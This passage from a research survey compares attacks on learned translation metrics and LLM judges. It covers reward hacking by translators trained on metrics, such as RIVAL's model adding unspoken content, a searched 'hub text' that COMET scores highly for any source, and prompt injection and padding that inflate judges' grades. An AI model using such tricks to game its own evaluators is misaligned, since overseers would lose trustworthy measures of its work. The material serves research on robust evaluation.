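Training with MetricX alone as the reward ruined the model. The language check fixed the worst of the problem, but spBLEU was still lower than before training, which Liu and colleagues attribute to added content. Word matching brought the outputs close to the references in length and raised spBLEU above its starting value. Liu and colleagues also interpret the short outputs in the second row as omissions, but this is less certain because nearly all of those outputs were in the wrong language, and the same content can take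 far fewer tokens in one language than in another.

Liu and colleagues write that the full reward did best on both measures, but their XCOMET score was slightly higher without word matching (70.84 compared with 70.25). This discrepancy supports their argument, because it suggests that XCOMET, like MetricX, deducts too little for added content. It is another case of metric interference, since a developer who relied on XCOMET, a related metric, would have dropped the word matching and kept the worse model.

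The choice of 20 as the weight also depended on which metric to trust. As the weight rose from 0 to 20, spBLEU on a validation set rose from 12.88 to 19.71, while MetricX worsened overall, from −4.38 to −5.27. At 25, all the measures got worse. The researchers followed spBLEU, which needs human references, so tuning the reward depended on some human translations even though training used only untranslated text.

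On the full test of 1,414 language directions, the combined reward raised LLaMAX's average spBLEU from 17.27 to 19.49. The average grade for its translations from Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model that judged them with access to the references, rose from 57.25 to 67.03. Two other models improved less in spBLEU, Qwen3 from 13.75 to 14.25 and TranslateGemma from 16.01 to 16.97. Human annotators compared LLaMAX's translations from before and after training in two directions. They preferred the new ones in 42% of Azerbaijani–Portuguese cases and the old ones in 24%, and the figures for English–Kannada were 51% and 10%. The improvement is probably real, since neither the judge nor the annotators contributed to the reward. The lower rate of wrong-language output is weaker evidence, because the program that measured it also supplied the reward.

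Even after the improvement, the retrained LLaMAX scored well below NLLB, the older and much smaller model that He, Wang and colleagues had used. NLLB averaged 24.32 in spBLEU on the same test.

### A reward model that keeps up with the translator

Both repairs so far depend on someone noticing a fault and writing a check for it. Pang and colleagues had considered an alternative, which is to retrain the scorer on the system's latest outputs. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *RIVAL* for Chinese–English video subtitles at Bilibili, a Chinese video company, using another language model's translations in place of human ratings.

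They first trained a larger version of Qwen2.5 as a reward model to distinguish good translations by GPT-4o from weaker ones by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. It was right 99.5% of the time. They then kept the reward model fixed and trained the smaller Qwen with GRPO to increase its reward. The reward rose steadily, but the model started to translate things that nobody in the video had said, and it ended up worse than a copy trained to imitate GPT-4o's translations.

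The 99.5% was misleading because the reward model had learned to distinguish GPT-4o from the original Qwen, and training soon changed how Qwen translated. When GPT-4o graded the translations, the gap between the two models narrowed and then widened again, while the reward still indicated progress.

RIVAL alternates between the two models. In each round the current translator produces new translations, the reward model learns to score GPT-4o's versions above them, and the translator then trains on the updated reward. Formally, the two models pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

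min over r, max over π of E[r(x, y from π)] − E[r(x, y from the strong translator)]

The reward model r is trained to make the difference as negative as possible, and the translator π is trained to raise it, with a limit on how far π may move from its original version. The reward model is also still trained on some translations from earlier rounds, so that it can still detect the faults it has already learned.

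| Translator | GPT-4o's average grade | COMETkiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5 7B | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Fine-tuned to imitate GPT-4o | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| RIVAL, first round | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| RIVAL, second round | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| RIVAL, third round | 3.53 | 66.49 |

The second round brought a clear gain, which supports the idea that the first reward model had become outdated. In the third round, GPT-4o's grade fell while COMETkiwi's score rose slightly, and Li, Yu and colleagues trust GPT-4o's grade more. They suspect that a reward based only on comparisons leaves the translator too much freedom. But GPT-4o isn't a neutral judge, since the translator was learning to match GPT-4o's translations.

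To remedy this, RIVAL has the reward model also predict each translation's BLEU score, using a second output on the same network. On English–Chinese news translation, BLEU fell from 33.3 to 30.1 over three rounds without this addition and rose from 34.8 to 39.4 with it. COMETkiwi rose in both cases. Plain imitation reached 38.8 BLEU, so the gain was small for so much extra training, although RIVAL did less harm than imitation to translation between English and German, which wasn't part of the training.

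The method is affordable because it replaces human ratings with a rule that GPT-4o's translation is always better than the weaker model's. The rule becomes less accurate as the weaker model improves. Once some of that model's translations are better than GPT-4o's, the reward model learns to give good translations lower scores. Li, Yu and colleagues remove pairs that are too similar, which helps when the two translations are equally good but not when the weaker model's is better.

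### One text for every sentence

Training a translation system on a metric exposes only the faults that the system happens to reach. Training on BLEURT led Yan and colleagues' systems to produce a hotel review that BLEURT rates highly for any source, but training on COMET produced nothing similar. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025), in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, searched directly, without a translation system, for a text that COMET rates highly whatever the source and reference.

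The attack targeted the 2022 version of COMET. COMET encodes the hypothesis separately from the other texts, so an attacker can first search for a vector that scores well and then look for words to match it.

1. *Find a vector.* They started from the average vector of the reference translations in the WMT 2023 test set. Then they adjusted it by gradient descent to maximise its total score against all the sources and references, leaving COMET itself unchanged.
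2. *Turn it into text.* They fine-tuned a language model to reconstruct sentences from their COMET vectors, using a million Japanese sentences for the Japanese version. Given the vector from the first step, it produced 1,024 candidate texts, and they kept the one with the highest total score.
3. *Refine the text.* At each position in turn, a program tried every token in the vocabulary and kept whichever raised the total score most. It went through the text repeatedly until no replacement helped.

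The third step requires a very large number of trials, but each one takes little computation because of COMET's design. The vectors for all the sources and references don't change, so the program has to encode only the new hypothesis.

They then tested the text on WMT 2024, which they had not used in the search. For comparison, they had M2M100, an older translation model with 418 million parameters, translate every sentence individually. The table gives COMET and chrF scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

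| Hypothesis | COMET, English–Japanese | chrF, English–Japanese | COMET, English–German | chrF, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100's translations | 71.4 | 21.4 | 66.0 | 46.6 |
| Vector from step 1 (no text) | 91.1 | – | 97.1 | – |
| Text from step 2 | 61.3 | 4.2 | 46.6 | 16.3 |
| Text from step 3 | 79.1 | 2.7 | 67.8 | 12.6 |

The Japanese text from step 2 looks like a natural sentence. After step 3 it is gibberish, with a Czech word at the start, scattered Chinese characters, several symbols and fragments of Japanese. COMET scores this gibberish 89.6 as a translation of "It's a year of transition for me".

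M2M100 is a weak translation system, and the fixed text outscores it by only 1.8 points in German. Zouhar and colleagues measured about 84 for a good English–German system with the same version of COMET, though on other sentences, so the fixed text wouldn't outscore a modern system. Its scores also vary much less than M2M100's. In Japanese, the standard deviation was 6.9 for the fixed text and 15.4 for M2M100's translations, so M2M100's average includes some very poor scores as well as very good ones.

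A better comparison is with other unrelated text. Zouhar and colleagues found that random German sentences averaged about 37 when scored as English–German translations, while the text found by the search scores about 68.

Some other text may score far higher than 68. The vector from step 1 scored 97.1 in German, almost 30 points more than the final text. There may be no text whose vector is close to that one, but the search also changes only one token at a time and stops when no single change helps. A search that changed several tokens at once might find a text that scores higher.

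### Why such a text exists

Deguchi and colleagues explain their result by *hubness*, a property of spaces with many dimensions that Radovanović and colleagues described in 2010. Some points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others.

Suppose each text has a vector of 1,000 numbers, drawn at random with mean 0 and variance 1. Any two vectors are then almost always about √2000, or 44.7, apart, but each is only about √1000, or 31.6, from the centre. A point at the centre is therefore closer to practically every text than any other text is. This doesn't happen with many random points in two dimensions, because most of them have a neighbour much closer than the centre.

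Hubs also occur without an attacker and have long been a problem for embedding-based search engines. *Adversarial hubs*, which someone creates on purpose, are more effective. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) describes an image altered so that a search system would return it for unrelated text queries. Although it was optimised on only 100 captions, the image had a median rank of 1 with most of the models tested, ahead of the images that actually matched. A sound clip made in the same way had a median rank of about 1.5. Deguchi and colleagues needed the second and third steps because text, unlike an image, can't be changed by tiny amounts, so gradient descent doesn't work on it directly.

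Hubness probably explains part of COMET's weakness, and starting the search from the average reference vector is consistent with that. But COMET's score is the output of a trained network, not a distance, and the search maximised it without requiring the vector to be close to anything. The final vector could score highly because of a quirk of the network in a region that training never covered. Measuring how far the vector lies from the references would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

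Under either explanation, the text should work in other languages too, because COMET uses the same encoder and scoring network for all of them. In the version they published in March 2026, *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Text*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai report that the hub text generalises to other language pairs, including Japanese–English and German–English.

### What a count of characters reveals

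The Japanese hub text is easy to detect with chrF, where it scores only 2.7. chrF counts the runs of characters a text shares with its reference, and one short string can't share many with thousands of different references. The same string can still score well on COMET, which compares vectors, because one vector can be close to thousands of others. In German, the refinement in step 3 raised COMET by 21 points but lowered chrF from 16.3 to 12.6.

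This makes a word-overlap check hard to evade with a universal text, even for an attacker who knows about the check. Caglayan and colleagues' universal video caption scored well on BLEU largely because each video had many references. With a single reference per sentence, the attacker would have to know the reference and write a different text for each sentence. A language check would probably also reject the Japanese hub text in its present form, because the text mixes several languages.

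Deguchi and colleagues recommend using sanity checks or several metrics, and they warn that some people rely on COMET alone, for instance to filter training data. chrF can serve as a sanity check even though it is bad at ranking good systems, because it only has to flag texts that have almost nothing in common with the reference.

The check can't be used when there is nothing to compare character by character. CLIP, a network that OpenAI published in 2021, converts images and texts into vectors in a shared space, and researchers evaluate image captions by the similarity between the caption's vector and the image's. In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) found a single text that CLIP scores at least as high as human captions for many images in two standard collections. The approach also worked on systems that retrieve captions for an image. A developer can compare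 a suspicious caption with human captions of the same image if any exist, but much of CLIP's appeal is that it can evaluate captions without them.

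## Which weaknesses carried over from learned metrics to LLM judges

Researchers have fooled COMET with a hub text and a GPT-4 judge with a null model, but these results don't show which scorer is easier to fool, because the texts, tasks and scales all differ. The best evidence comes from the few studies that gave the same altered texts to both kinds of scorer, so the verdicts in the table rest mainly on those studies.

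| Weakness of learned metrics | In LLM judges | Judges tested |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed text or phrase raises every score | Carried over, but with different texts | FlanT5, GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini |
| Wrong facts, numbers and names cost little | Reduced | GPT-4 (2023) |
| Missing text costs nothing | Mostly absent | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, Claude 4.5 |
| Text in the wrong language scores well | Reduced | GPT-4 (2023) |
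| Added text raises the score | Reduced | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, Claude 4.5 |
| The scorer favours its own kind of output | Carried over for machine-written text, unclear for a judge's own family | GPT-5-mini, Claude 4.5 |
| The scorer neglects the source or reference | Changed in form | GPT-4 (2023), GPT-4o-mini |

None of these judges dates from 2026.

### Phrases that suit any summary

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) compares six scorers that rate how well a summary agrees with its source. Five of them, including UniEval, use trained components. The sixth is an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini prompted to give a grade.

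Researchers looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the summaries each scorer rated highest, which led them to the phrase "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document. Neither contains any facts from the source, but when one of them replaced the summary, four of the five trained metrics scored it more than 0.2 higher on average than the real summary, on scales of 0 to 1. Appending one to the real summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's factual errors did. The LLM judge's score hardly changed.

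This is good evidence that GPT-4o-mini doesn't favour these particular phrases as the trained metrics do. It is weaker evidence about universal texts in general, because nobody optimised a phrase against GPT-4o-mini. Raina, Liusie and Gales did optimise their phrases, which raised FlanT5's grades for summaries but lowered GPT-3.5's. Researchers have found universal texts for both kinds of scorer, but a text that works on one scorer often fails on another. These comparisons didn't test COMET's hub text or BLEURT's hotel review on an LLM judge, though it seems unlikely that a judge would rate either highly.

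### Wrong numbers and tied grades

For translation, the main comparison uses ACES, a collection of 36,476 contrastive examples covering 146 language pairs. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) used it to test the metrics in that year's WMT competition. One was GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to mark the errors in a translation without using a reference.

GEMBA-MQM scored only 6.4 out of a possible 29.1 overall, compared with 12.0 for BLEURT, 13.5 for COMET and 18.0 for COMETkiwi. But the calculation counts ties as wrong answers, and LLM judges often give tied scores. With another prompt, for grades from 0 to 100, GPT-4 used only seven different grades across the whole collection.

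Suppose a judge ranks 45 of 100 pairs correctly and 15 wrongly, and ties on the other 40. If ties count as errors, the correlation is (45 − 55)/100 = −0.10, slightly worse than a coin toss. Without the ties it would be (45 − 15)/60 = 0.50. A learned metric practically never ties because its scores have many decimals, and even a meaningless difference of 0.0001 can count as a correct ranking.

Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, therefore also measured the average score gap between the good and the worse translation. They divided each scorer's gap by the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) of its scores on ordinary WMT translations. Each table cell gives the correlation, then the gap.

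| Error | BLEURT | MetricX-23 | MetricX-23, QE version | GEMBA-MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.43 / 0.18 | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.65 / 0.90 | 0.15 / 1.57 |
| Added content | 0.44 / 0.09 | −0.03 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.58 |
| Omitted content | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.57 / 0.18 | 0.68 / 0.41 | 0.28 / 1.13 |
| Untranslated text | 0.74 / 1.55 | 0.47 / −0.02 | 0.38 / 0.10 | 0.09 / 2.38 |
| Wrong language | 0.54 / 0.73 | −0.49 / −0.62 | −0.70 / −1.16 | −0.15 / 0.33 |

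The two measures give nearly opposite rankings. GEMBA-MQM apparently misses many errors but deducts a lot for those it finds, while BLEURT ranks more pairs correctly but by small margins. But the gaps probably make the judge look better than it is. If it gives most ordinary translations nearly the same score, its interquartile range is small, which makes every gap look large.

In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, COMET selected translations with wrong years because it lowered their scores too little. A metric that misses half the wrong years and penalises the rest heavily might select better translations, but ACES doesn't test this.

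On 10,270 examples with wrong numbers, names, dates, units or invented words, the LLM judge GEMBA-MQM reached a correlation of 0.29 even with ties counted against it, compared with 0.14 for BLEURT and 0.11 for COMET, both older metrics. MetricX-23 did much better, at 0.66, and the COMET version in the 2022 competition had reached 0.46. Small judges had far more trouble. Llama-2 7B, given a reference, graded the better translation higher in only about a fifth of the mistranslation pairs.

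Moghe and colleagues also tested whether scorers could locate the errors, requiring the marked words to match the planted error exactly. GEMBA-MQM got an F1 score of 8.7 out of 100, and XCOMET got 10.6. Marks derived from COMET's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the network connects words, got 26.9. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the collection labels only the planted error, so a scorer loses points for correctly marking another error in the same translation. GEMBA-MQM's low score is therefore weak evidence that it can't find errors.

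### Marathi for Hindi

Each wrong-language example pairs a machine translation into the requested language with a good human translation into a related one, such as Marathi instead of Hindi. The human translation counts as worse because it is in the wrong language. The QE version of MetricX-23 scored the machine translation higher in only 15% of pairs, COMETkiwi in 35%, COMET in 54%, and BLEURT in 77%. chrF, which only compares characters and words, did so in 85%.

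GEMBA-MQM scored the text in the correct language higher in 42% of pairs. That text also scored higher on average, so many of the remaining pairs must have been ties or had only a small gap in favor of the wrong language. The judge is still less reliable here than a character count. The test itself may be part of the difficulty, because the text in the wrong language is a human translation and may be more accurate than the machine translation.

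The prompt and the reference make a large difference. When asked only to grade each translation, GPT-4 scored the one in the correct language higher in 51% of pairs with a reference and 16% without one. The fault is easier to fix in a judge than in COMET, because a developer can name the required language in a judge's prompt, whereas COMET has no input for it. But these results suggest that developers should still run a separate language check.

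### Deleted sentences and reversed verdicts

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested newer judges with longer texts. They used seven collections of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, with a reference for each text. They altered the texts and calculated the standardised change in score:

d = (mean after − mean before) / √((σ²after + σ²before) / 2)

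A positive d means the score rose. The score should fall after an edit that removes or reverses information, and it shouldn't rise after an edit that adds none. The table shows d for a collection of reviews from classroom peer grading. The edits in the first two rows remove or reverse information, and those in the other four add none.

| Edit | BLEU | BERTScore | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
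|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −0.19 | +0.05 | −0.59 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Reverse the review's verdict | +0.63 | −0.06 | −0.26 | −1.09 | −0.99 |
| Add meaningless sentences | +0.41 | +0.10 | +0.30 | +0.04 | +0.10 |
| Rephrase | +0.68 | −0.02 | +0.52 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Hedge every claim | +0.58 | −0.02 | +0.74 | +0.12 | +0.13 |
| Exaggerate every claim | +0.64 | 0.00 | +0.52 | +0.11 | +0.13 |

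The judges clearly did better than both older metrics in the first two rows. Reversing a review's verdict while keeping its vocabulary is a larger version of the negation tests that BERTScore failed in 2021, and its scores barely changed here either. BLEU scores rose, probably because the rewritten reviews were longer and incurred a smaller brevity penalty.

All four judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lowered their scores significantly in all seven collections when sentences were deleted, and also when a summariser cut the text to about a tenth of its length. BERTScore, which had failed truncation tests in 2022, rose by 1.33 when conference reviews were summarised this way, while Sonnet's score fell by 0.96.

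BERTScore's scores barely respond to anything on this collection, so its apparently perfect robustness in the last three rows means little. Its correlation with human ratings was −0.13, compared with 0.46 to 0.54 for the judges. Resistance to an attack is useful evidence only if the metric also gives damaged text a lower score.

### Padding and polish

Xu and colleagues counted a judge as failing if its average score rose significantly after an edit that added no information. Sonnet failed 18 of 30 such tests, GPT-5-mini 19, Haiku 20 and GPT-4o-mini 26. These totals combine different kinds of edits. Adding meaningless sentences raised the score in only 7 of 28 tests, all of them on peer reviews, but rephrasing raised it in 22 of 28.

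Plain padding has therefore lost much of its effect since 2023, when padded lists fooled Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5. Ramprasad and Wallace similarly found that appending random source sentences to inaccurate summaries raised most trained metrics' scores at least as much as correcting the errors did, but this was not true of GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Some increase is defensible if a metric measures the share of a summary that is accurate, since the added sentences are true, but the original errors remain.

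The better judges' failures under rephrasing are mostly small. A paired test can detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, but a shift that small would seldom change an important grade. The shifts were larger on a collection of long answers to questions. Hedging the claims raised Haiku's score by 0.48 and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.79, while exaggerating them raised those scores by 0.40 and 0.62. BERTScore changed by at most 0.01 in both cases.

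Hedging and exaggeration are opposites, so a preference for either cautious or confident claims can't explain why both raised the grade. The likelier cause is that a language model rewrote the text in both cases. The new version may have been clearer, since Xu and colleagues let the model reorganise a text when rephrasing it, but they had no human ratings of the results. Whether a higher grade is a mistake depends on whether the developer wants to reward good writing or only content.

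### Answers that Claude wrote

Prism-src favoured translations like its own, and Prometheus 2 overrated translations it had selected. It is harder to establish whether a judge favours text from models in its own family when the judge wasn't used to select that text.

In one test in *Scoring Rules!*, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote replacement texts from limited information, such as only the question or the opening of a news article. Xu and colleagues expected the replacements to be worse than the originals, but the judges often scored them higher.

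| Judge | Summaries | Long answers | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.47 | +0.81 | +1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.28 | +0.69 | +1.18 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.12 | +0.51 | +1.01 |

Haiku, which wrote all the replacement texts, gave them the largest score increase in all three collections. Another model from the same family gave the second largest, and the judge from another company gave the smallest. You would expect this order if judges favour their own family, but the differences are small compared with the margins of error, about 0.15 to 0.2 each way. The evidence for this preference would be much stronger if GPT-5-mini had written some of the texts and the order had reversed for those.

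GPT-5-mini's large increase for medical answers needs a different explanation. The original answers in that collection were also machine-generated, and Haiku may know enough medicine to have written better ones from the question alone, in which case the judges were right. BERTScore changed by only −0.11 on the same answers, but it might not rise for a better answer in different words. The case against the judges is stronger for summaries, because a model that has seen only the start of an article can't reliably summarise the rest.

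### When the judge already knows the answer

Many learned metrics that receive both a source and a reference make little use of the source. Amrhein and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "The air in the house was cooler than in the apartment." Two translations add a broken air conditioner as the reason, but one puts it in the apartment and the other in the house. The reference doesn't give a reason, but if the source does, a scorer can use the source to identify the correct translation.

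Adding the reason to the source raised COMET's correlation by 0.04 and MetricX-23's by 0.004. COMETkiwi, which doesn't use a reference, gained 0.45. GEMBA-MQM gained 1.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the share of pairs it ranked correctly rose by about 55 percentage points. But GEMBA-MQM did poorly on another test, in which only the source shows whether a person with a given occupation is a man or a woman. It usually chose correctly for women and incorrectly for men, as if it favoured the female form regardless of the source.

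Ramprasad and Wallace found another way a judge can neglect its source. They used Wikipedia articles and versions altered to state something false. Suppose an altered article says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. A summary that places it in Rome agrees with the source, so it should get a higher consistency score than one that places it in Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrongly preferred the unsupported summary in 3.1% of cases with altered articles, compared with 0.2% with the originals. It also separated supported from unsupported summaries less clearly when the articles were altered.

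The error is still rare, at 3.1%, but it would occur where a developer most needs the source, such as with fiction or recently changed facts. COMET has no comparable store of world knowledge, although its encoder's training may somewhat influence its scores.

GPT-4o-mini also neglected the reference in a more basic test. Xu and colleagues replaced each review with one of a different paper or essay, and in two of the three review collections GPT-4o-mini's average score did not fall significantly. For conference reviews, Sonnet's score fell by 3.99 standard deviations and BERTScore's by 0.57. GPT-4o-mini may have graded how good the review sounded and barely compared it with the reference. Zhao and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which judges given the correct answer accepted a blank space as a correct response.

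### The same model with a different question

Some of these failures come from the way a developer uses the language model. Xu and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 both as an ordinary judge and inside a new metric that works as follows:

1. Split the reference into separate claims.
2. Ask Haiku, for each claim, whether the text supports it, and calculate the share it supports.
3. Do the same with references for unrelated tasks, four of them in the experiments.
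4. Subtract the average share for the unrelated references from the share for the correct one.

A review that supports 60% of the claims in its own reference and 10% of those in the unrelated references scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. General praise would fit many references, so the subtraction largely cancels its effect.

As an ordinary judge, Haiku failed 20 of the 30 tests with edits that add no information. The new metric failed none of them, and it failed 3 of the 37 tests with damaged texts, compared with 5 for the judge. An earlier metric that compares whole texts instead of claims also passed all 30 tests with uninformative edits, but it failed 15 of the 37 with damaged texts. The new metric agrees less with people than the Haiku judge does. Its correlations with human ratings on four collections ranged from 0.20 to 0.47, while the judge's ranged from 0.32 to 0.57.

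The design comes from mutual information, a measure I(X; Y) of how much a text X reveals about its reference Y. If σ is any edit made without access to the reference, then

I(σ(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

because rewording a text can't add information that its writer didn't have. A real metric only estimates this quantity. If its average error is at most ε for every possible edit, an edit can raise the average score by no more than 2ε, since the estimate can be ε too low before the edit and ε too high after it. The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because attackers search for texts on which the error is large. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that ε may be large for unusual texts and leave tests against an adaptive attacker to future work.

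Subtraction has one advantage that doesn't depend on a small ε. If someone submits the same text for every task, and the unrelated references come from the same pool as the correct ones, the text's average score is the same against both, so the average difference is zero. This holds even if the text makes Haiku answer yes to every claim. Subtraction should also cancel the average advantage of COMET's hub text, provided references are available. However, Xu and colleagues didn't test universal texts, and an attacker could still write a different text for each task.

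### Weaknesses that only judges have

If a translation contains a request for full marks, COMET scores the request as bad translation, but an LLM judge may follow it. Simple separators between the instructions and the answer stopped hardly any attacks in tests by Li, Xu and colleagues, but better separation could reduce the problem.

Sensitivity to the order of the answers is also new, because a metric that scores each hypothesis separately gives the same scores in any order. An LLM judge can avoid the problem by giving each answer an absolute score, but Raina, Liusie and Gales found absolute scoring easier to attack with their adversarial phrases than comparative judging.

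LLM judges are also harder to hold constant than learned metrics. When Moghe and colleagues ran GEMBA-MQM on ACES again, its overall score was 8.8 instead of 6.4. They attribute the difference to either a change in the GPT-4 model behind the service or a different way of weighting errors. COMET's scores can also shift between software versions, but a researcher can keep a copy of COMET and rerun it.

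### What attackers lost

Deguchi and colleagues' search for the hub text relied on COMET encoding each text separately. An LLM judge processes the answer together with the source or reference, so an attacker has no single vector to target and must evaluate each candidate separately against every input.

LLM judges process their input texts together, which makes a universal adversarial text harder to find but doesn't rule one out. BLEURT also processes the hypothesis and reference together, and the hotel review still worked as a universal text against it. Raina, Liusie and Gales found their four words without using a sentence vector. Companies also make the search harder by keeping a judge's parameters private, but the null model's imitation of the judge's prompt worked on GPT-4 without access to its parameters.

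Testing the same attacks on learned metrics and LLM judges would take little work, because WMT's 2026 *Task description* invites outside researchers to submit challenge sets, which the organisers add to the test data for every participating metric. A set containing the hub text, the hotel review and the phrases that fooled FlanT5 would show whether any of them works on both kinds of scorer.

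## Which lessons the judge-attack papers found a second time

Researchers who attacked LLM judges reached several conclusions that others had already published about learned metrics and exam graders. For example, both groups found that a scorer can agree well with people and still be easy to fool. The judge researchers may have overlooked the earlier work, or they may have had good reason to test its conclusions again. Their reference lists only partly show what they built on.

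### What the researchers cited

Raina, Liusie and Gales present their 2024 paper as the first study of how well LLM assessors resist adversarial attacks. They mean only general models prompted to grade, such as Llama and GPT, and cite their group's 2020 attack on a speaking-test grader as earlier work on other systems. The claim is still a little too broad, because Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had already used padded lists to fool LLM judges in 2023. In their conclusion, Raina, Liusie and Gales limit the claim to universal attacks, which is easier to defend.

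They could have cited at least twelve studies of weaknesses in learned metrics and trained graders from 2019 to 2023:

- 2019: Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues on ADEM
- 2020: Filighera and colleagues, Ding and colleagues, Caglayan and colleagues
- 2021: Sai, Dixit and colleagues
- 2022: Amrhein and Sennrich, Deriu and colleagues, Pang and colleagues, Leiter and colleagues, and He, Zhang and colleagues
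- 2023: Yan and colleagues, Huang and Baldwin

The table gives the number of these studies in four complete reference lists, two from papers on judges and two from papers on metrics.

| Paper | Entries in its list | Of the twelve studies | Closest other entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024 | 59 | 0 | Their group's 2020 attack on a grader |
| Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026 | 54 | 0 | BLEURT, BLEU and ROUGE, as scorers |
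| Yan and colleagues, 2023 | 36 | 2 | Two studies of BERTScore's faults |
| Deguchi and colleagues, January 2026 version | 23 | 0 | Adversarial hubs in image and sound search |

The two judge papers list 113 references between them and cite none of the twelve studies. Raina, Liusie and Gales cite COMET and BERTScore, but only as examples of metrics.

In their main discussion of related work, Zheng, Pang and colleagues, who built the null models, trace their attack to adversarial examples for question answering, document classification and sentiment analysis, and mention no attack on a translation metric. However, both they and Li, Xu and colleagues cite *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (2024), by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, about using a language model to attack evaluators of generated text. Both groups could have learned of findings about metrics indirectly, through a paper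 like this, and a count of direct citations would miss that.

Metric researchers overlooked just as much related work. Deguchi and colleagues cite no attack on an LLM judge. They also omit Yan and colleagues' hotel review and Amrhein and Sennrich's 2022 case study of COMET, yet they claim to be the first to reveal critical vulnerabilities in COMET. That claim is harder to defend than Raina, Liusie and Gales's. Their paper is short and grew out of a contest to find weaknesses in metrics at a Japanese workshop in 2025, which may explain some of the omissions.

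Yan and colleagues wrote before the judge attacks appeared, but they could have cited Deriu and colleagues, who had trained chatbots against metrics a year earlier and had also ended up with one reply for everything.

### Six lessons and their dates

The next table gives the date of the earliest clear example of each lesson in the research covered so far. Someone may have made the same point earlier.

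| Lesson | Learned metrics and trained graders | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people doesn't certify robustness | 2020, speaking-test grader | 2024, null models |
| Optimisation finds failures that fixed tests miss | 2019, ADEM | 2024, null models |
| Don't report results on the scorer you optimised | 2021, MBR decoding with BLEURT | 2025, Prometheus 2 |
| Combine unlike scorers | 2020, speaking-test grader | By 2026, RobustJudge |
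| Train on degenerate examples | 2020, BLEURT | 2025, empty openings |
| Add cheap checks | 2018, detector for BABEL essays | 2024, perplexity filter |

A metric can agree well with human raters and still be vulnerable to attack. The 2020 attack on the speaking-test grader barely changed its correlation with expert scores. Four years later, Zheng, Pang and colleagues compared two Llama-3 judges with human preferences as a sanity check before attacking them. The smaller judge agreed with people 56.0% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT (57.3%), and the larger one about as often as GPT-4. Both passed the check, but the null-model attack still worked on them.

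Li, Xu and colleagues accept this lesson for judges, criticising existing benchmarks for testing agreement with people and overlooking security. But to check whether an attack has changed the real quality of a translation or summary, they rely on BLEURT, which they justify by its correlation of 0.868 with human ratings on 200 hand-picked outputs. Three of their six translation directions start from English, and two of those, into German and Chinese, are the directions in which training on BLEURT had made Yan and colleagues' systems collapse. BLEURT's score is part of the formula that defines a successful attack, so its mistakes can change the results. The damage is probably limited, because nobody was optimising the answers to score well on BLEURT.

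They were more careful with code. They measured its quality with CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU for programs, and checked whether the CodeBLEU score moved in the same direction as human opinion when an answer changed. The two agreed in 44 of the 53 cases where people found that the code had got worse, and in 87 of the 113 where the working part of the code was unchanged. This is close to a perturbation test, and a similar check on BLEURT would have been more informative than the correlation.

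*Optimisation versus fixed tests.* Yan and colleagues found adversarial texts by training on the metric's own scores, and contrasted this with Sai and colleagues' planted errors. The lesson needs qualifying for judges. Zheng, Pang and colleagues found that an optimised string of tokens didn't work on GPT-4 by itself, but did strengthen their handwritten imitation of the judge's prompt. In Li, Xu and colleagues' translation tests, a handwritten combination of injected instructions beat all seven optimised attacks on every judge and every measure.

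Raina, Liusie and Gales also tried Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a more sophisticated search that uses the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens. Starting from their best phrase for overall summary quality, the search worsened the attacked summary's average rank from 1.03 to 2.42 out of 16. This is a weak test of the method, because the summary already ranked first almost every time with the starting phrase, which left little to improve. Li, Xu and colleagues' result is also limited, because they gave each search a fixed budget and often optimised on a different model from the one they attacked. Still, an LLM judge can follow written instructions, so a human attacker can try to manipulate it in a way that was not possible with COMET.

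Pombal and colleagues brought the lesson about reporting results on the optimised scorer directly from metric research to judges, by testing COMET and the judge Prometheus 2 in the same paper. As a related precaution, the judge-attack papers develop an attack on one set of questions and test it on another. When Zheng, Pang and colleagues instead optimised on the benchmark's own questions, the win rate with the smaller Llama-3 judge rose only from 95.4% to 99.8%. Testing on separate questions shows that an attack works on new inputs, but not that it works on another judge.

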